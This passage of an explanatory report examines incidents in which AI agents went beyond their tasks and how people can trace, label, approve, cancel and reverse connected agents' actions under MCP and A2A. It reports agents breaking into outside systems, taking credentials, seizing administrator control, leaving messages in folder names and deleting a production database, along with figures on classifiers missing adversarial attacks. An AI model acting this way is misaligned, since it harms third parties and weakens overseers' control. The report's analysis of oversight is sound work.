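Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, so the tendency depends heavily on the model's instructions and harness. Comparing solvable tasks with impossible ones would show how much the impossible ones contributed, and testing earlier versions of the model could show when the tendency appeared.

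METR could not run such tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR's remit also did not cover the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents and how those motives arose, ideally with independent researchers.

On present evidence, the best explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents had learned to look for forbidden ways to complete tasks, and then received tasks they could not complete in any permitted way. Misunderstanding played little part in that attack, but it was probably the main reason Anthropic's incidents began.

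### Do tests without safeguards exaggerate the risk?

All these tests asked agents to carry out cyberattacks and removed protections that ordinary customers' agents have. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction is the best evidence that the results overstate the risk in its products. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. These are the developers' own findings, made after they knew what to look for. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI came forward, which counts against some commentators' suspicion, reported by Pinsent Masons, of a publicity stunt.

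The agents still harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, by taking their credentials and private data. Missing filters help explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they chose to go beyond their tasks. Developers need to test models without some safeguards to find out what the models can do, so testing will remain risky even if finished products are much safer.

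The behaviour also appeared when OpenAI had not asked for a cyberattack. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task relied on online files that it could not open. It tried to break through the package repository to reach the internet. Another agent had to set the time shown on a social media post. It found no button for this and took administrator control of its environment instead. Both cases were training exercises without the safeguards of a finished product, but the tasks resemble ordinary office work.

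### Can these cases show how often agents overreach?

The published rates differ widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. The tasks, instructions and internet access differed too. The 700 agents at OpenAI can't be treated as 700 independent cases, because they recruited and helped one another through a shared board.

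None of these figures measures how often agents exceed their authorisation in ordinary use. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction doesn't either, because it compares two versions of a test built around cyberattacks. An invoice agent isn't told to break into anything, and its harness may ask for approval before it acts. But it works with real accounts from the start, and it may face a task that it can't finish within its permissions.

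The number of public cases is also a poor guide to how often this happens, since it depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the affected companies it reached hadn't noticed them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

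To estimate the rate for its invoice agent, the accounts manager's firm would have to record how often the agent meets an obstacle it has no permission to get around, and what it does next. If a customer's address is missing, for example, the agent might report the problem or search a colleague's mailbox using a password it found in a shared file.

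## Can people see and stop what connected agents do?

If the invoice agent starts searching a colleague's mailbox, somebody at the firm has to notice, recognise that the search is wrong, stop it and repair any damage. MCP and A2A help with the first three steps of this oversight, but leave most of the work to the people who build and run the agents.

| Ability | What MCP provides | What A2A provides |
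|---|---|---|
| See | Standard fields for tracing a call | IDs for tasks and conversations, and a list of the client's tasks |
| Judge | Labels that describe a tool's risks, and a way for a server to ask the user a question | A pause for more information or authorisation |
| Intervene | A request to cancel | A request to cancel |
| Undo | No general method | No general method |

### Following a job from one system to the next

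Suppose a customer complains about receiving two reminders. To find out why, the manager may need records from the harness, the accounts server and the mail server, each of which numbers its entries differently. A trace identifier is a shared number that links them. Model Context Protocol fixed the names of three tracing fields in its July 2026 version. The main one, `traceparent`, travels in the `_meta` part of a call:

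```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-7d3a9c51e08b4f26a1c4d97be2530f68-5e1b0c9a72d4f836-01"
  }
}
```

The longest string identifies the whole job and stays the same in every call. The next string identifies the step that made this call. The first two digits give the version of the format, and the last two show whether the caller is recording the trace. The other two fields are `tracestate`, for data that particular monitoring products need, and `baggage`, for extra values such as a department's name. Baggage can reach every system further down the chain, so it shouldn't contain anything private.

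Each system that takes part records the name of its operation, the start and end times, and the step that called it. Monitoring software then assembles these records into a tree. For the day of customer visits, it might look like this:

```text
Arrange customer visits                  41.0 s
├─ MCP call: get_customer                 0.6 s
│  └─ Query to the records database       0.4 s
├─ A2A task: plan route                  35.0 s
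│  └─ No records from the route company
└─ MCP call: create_calendar_entry        0.9 s
```

MCP's tracing fields can supply the job-wide ID that Predoaia and colleagues found missing, if every system passes the ID on and keeps its own records. For A2A, Ghumare advises developers to record each step under its task and conversation IDs. He reports that builders complain about observability because a request can pass through several layers, each monitored separately.

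The tree above stops at the route company. The planning agent's firm can record when it created the task, which states the task passed through and what came back, but opaque execution hides the route agent's own tool calls. If the route company recorded those calls under the same trace identifier, the two firms could combine their records after a mistake. A firm that expects to need another firm's records should require them in its contract. Tracing also misses any channel that nobody thought to monitor, such as the folder names in which OpenAI's agents left messages.

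A complete trace can show that an agent called `send_email` at 14:02, but not why. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes this problem, based on a white paper from the security vendor Noma Security. A firm can log every MCP call and its reply. But when an agent loads a "skill", a file of written instructions, the firm can see only that the file loaded, and must guess whether it led the agent to delete something later. A model's written reasoning may offer clues, but it can omit or misstate what led to an action, so supervisors can't rely on it alone.

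### What MCP's labels tell the host

Before it runs a tool, the host can check how the server's author labelled it. MCP has had four of these labels, called tool annotations, since March 2025. Model Context Protocol gives their defaults and examples of how a client might use them:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
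| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the output for hostile content if true |

By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

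All four annotations are hints. A label is part of the tool's definition and does not affect the code the server runs. A hostile server can label a tool as read-only and still delete the firm's files when the host calls it. If the host skips confirmation for read-only tools, the false label is worse than no label, because the host would by default have asked before calling an unlabeled tool. A host can more safely act on labels that increase caution, because if an untrusted server labels its tool as destructive, the worst result of believing it is an unnecessary question.

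When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal for these labels, he asked how a client could use a label it can't trust. As a compromise, the project kept the labels, made them untrusted by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust any server that the user chose to install. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a firm needs a network block or a sandbox.

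Even when a tool is labeled honestly, none of the four labels directly shows whether people can reverse its actions. Sending an email adds something and destroys nothing, so an honest author could set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can reliably take the email back. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions would let the agent send it without asking. The host could also use `openWorldHint` to decide when to ask.

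A label on one tool also can't show whether the whole session contains the lethal trifecta. Developers have proposed further labels for private data and untrusted content. With these, a host could detect that an agent has read outside content and require approval before the agent sends anything. The protection would come from the host, since the labels do not make the model better at resisting planted instructions.

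### How many decisions can one person make?

Suppose the firm grows until it runs 50 agents, each making 200 tool calls an hour, and 5% of the calls need approval. That gives

50 × 200 × 0.05 = 500 decisions an hour

A manager who did nothing else would have about 7 seconds for each, enough to read a customer's name and the amount of a bill but not to find out whether the customer disputes it. If a proper check takes two minutes, the firm needs 17 people to keep up.

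Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents, using data from sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls made by customers' own agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

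Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The higher rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

Of the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the firm required approval only for irreversible actions, and the same rate applied, its 50 agents would request approval 80 times an hour, or once every 45 seconds. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher at a firm whose agents write to customers, because nearly half of the calls Anthropic studied were for software engineering. A Claude model also classified each call on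 its own, without seeing any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

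A controlled study gives more direct evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The totals Anthropic published imply this breakdown:

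| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), so in this study human review added almost nothing to the classifier.

The testers also became less careful over time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a point that a reviewer handling 500 requests an hour reaches in six minutes.

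The study probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers used a test environment and had no project to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result and doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. But the gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work.

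### What happens when someone cancels

If the manager takes five minutes to notice a problem, an agent making 200 calls an hour will have made about 17 more calls. She can tell the harness to end the loop, which prevents further calls, but servers and other agents may still be working on earlier requests.

Under the MCP specification, a client should cancel an ordinary call that takes too long, either by closing the reply stream from a remote server or by sending a cancellation notice to a local one. The client may restart its timer whenever the server reports progress, but it should still limit the total wait, or a faulty server could keep it waiting indefinitely.

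In Model Context Protocol, a server only has to acknowledge a `tasks/cancel` request, so a task can remain `working` afterwards and later become `completed`. The protocol also allows the client to delete its own records of the task as soon as it asks to cancel. A client that does so may never detect that the server completed the task anyway, so a careful host keeps the task's ID and continues to check its status.

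MCP's July version removed the method for listing tasks, because a server without sessions can't safely determine which tasks belong to which client. An MCP client that has lost a task's ID therefore has no standard way to find the task and cancel it, whereas an A2A client can find the task with `ListTasks`.

Ghumare notes that in A2A, a request to cancel a task that has already ended returns an error. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for an earlier version of A2A, developers should expect no more updates after a successful cancellation. Some work may still continue after the updates stop. If the route agent has passed part of the job to a third company, that part stops only if the route agent cancels it too, and the planning agent cannot see whether it did.

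To stop a job completely, the firm would have to:

1. End the agent's loop, so that it makes no new calls.
2. Cancel every outstanding MCP call and A2A task.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, bearing in mind that some access tokens may work until they expire.
4. Check which actions finished before the cancellation took effect.

### Why a draft is safer than a sent email

Cancelling a task doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Whether the firm can reverse an action depends mainly on who controls the result.

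| Action | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Delete the draft |
| Change a customer's record | Restore the old value, if the system kept it |
| Send an email | Send a correction, though the customer may already have acted on the first message |
| Make a payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money, which they may refuse or be unable to do |

An email draft stays within a firm's systems until somebody sends it, but after that the firm cannot make the recipient forget it or reverse what they decide. Software can make some actions easier to reverse. For example, a mail server could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, and an accounts system could mark invoices as deleted without erasing them.

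Backups matter because agents can also do serious damage inside a firm. Noma cites a case in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit, with no attacker involved, deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes.

### What developers disclose

Buyers will often find little information about how well people can supervise a particular agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Twenty of the agents supported MCP, and six, all on business platforms, supported A2A.

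| Publicly documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Four autonomous agents had no documented way to be stopped. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once, so a firm might have to halt all its useful agents to stop one faulty one. Users of 12 agents received either no usage information or only a warning when they reached a limit.

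The AI Agent Index also finds that developers disclose a safety evaluation of the whole agent for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, permissions and instructions also affect what it does, as OpenAI showed in tests with its products' harness.

These counts measure disclosure, which may differ from safety. A company can test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything about it, or document a stop button that works badly. The researchers did not test the agents, and Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30. Some products have probably changed since the end of 2025. Still, a firm can't base its decision on safeguards it can't find out about.

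### Approval, hard limits or narrower autonomy?

People who build and use agents disagree about how to supervise them. Some want a person to approve each step, some prefer firm limits with monitoring, and others would give agents fewer decisions to make.

Approving each step gives the manager the most control over a small job. She sees every letter before a customer does, and she may know something that software cannot check, such as a promise she made by phone. If the agent writes three letters a week, she has time to read them properly. But at 500 decisions an hour, the firm must pay for 17 reviewers or accept hasty approvals, which can mislead it into thinking that somebody has checked the work.

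Developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes instead. Software enforces the limits, while people watch for problems and intervene. The software applies a limit as strictly to the five-hundredth call as to the first, and the agent can work for hours without waiting for approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although the most active programmers may simply be more likely to choose it.

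The risk depends on how strictly the limits are enforced. A sandbox without a network connection blocks every upload over the network, whereas a classifier has to judge each case and sometimes gets it wrong. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with examples designed to defeat it, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch, but even rare ones accumulate over many calls. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the firm's 50 agents would make one dangerous call an hour. A classifier that missed 11% of them, as in the study with paid testers, would let one through about every nine hours, and monitoring might reveal it only after the damage was done.

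Noma argues for limiting agents' autonomy because a firm can't guarantee that every server and instruction file is safe, but can control what a misled agent is able to do. It recommends restricting an agent's tools, freedom to decide and permissions together, because each can increase the damage that the others allow. If the invoice agent has no access to the bank, a convincing email can't make it pay a thief, even if a reviewer and a classifier both miss the email.

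But people have to do the work that a restricted agent can't, and someone has to predict which permissions it will need. Users also tend to remove restrictions that slow them down. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about a type of command.

The three positions overlap in practice. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Noma wants human approval for irreversible actions. The available evidence is strongest against relying on step-by-step approval for large volumes of work. It is less help in choosing between hard limits and narrower autonomy, because much of it comes from companies that sell agents or security products, and none of these sources compares the two approaches on the same jobs.

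A firm can also choose a different method for each kind of action. The invoice agent could freely search the accounts and draft letters, and send routine reminders to known addresses after a ten-minute delay. It would need the manager's approval to send any letter that threatens legal action, and it would have no access to the bank.
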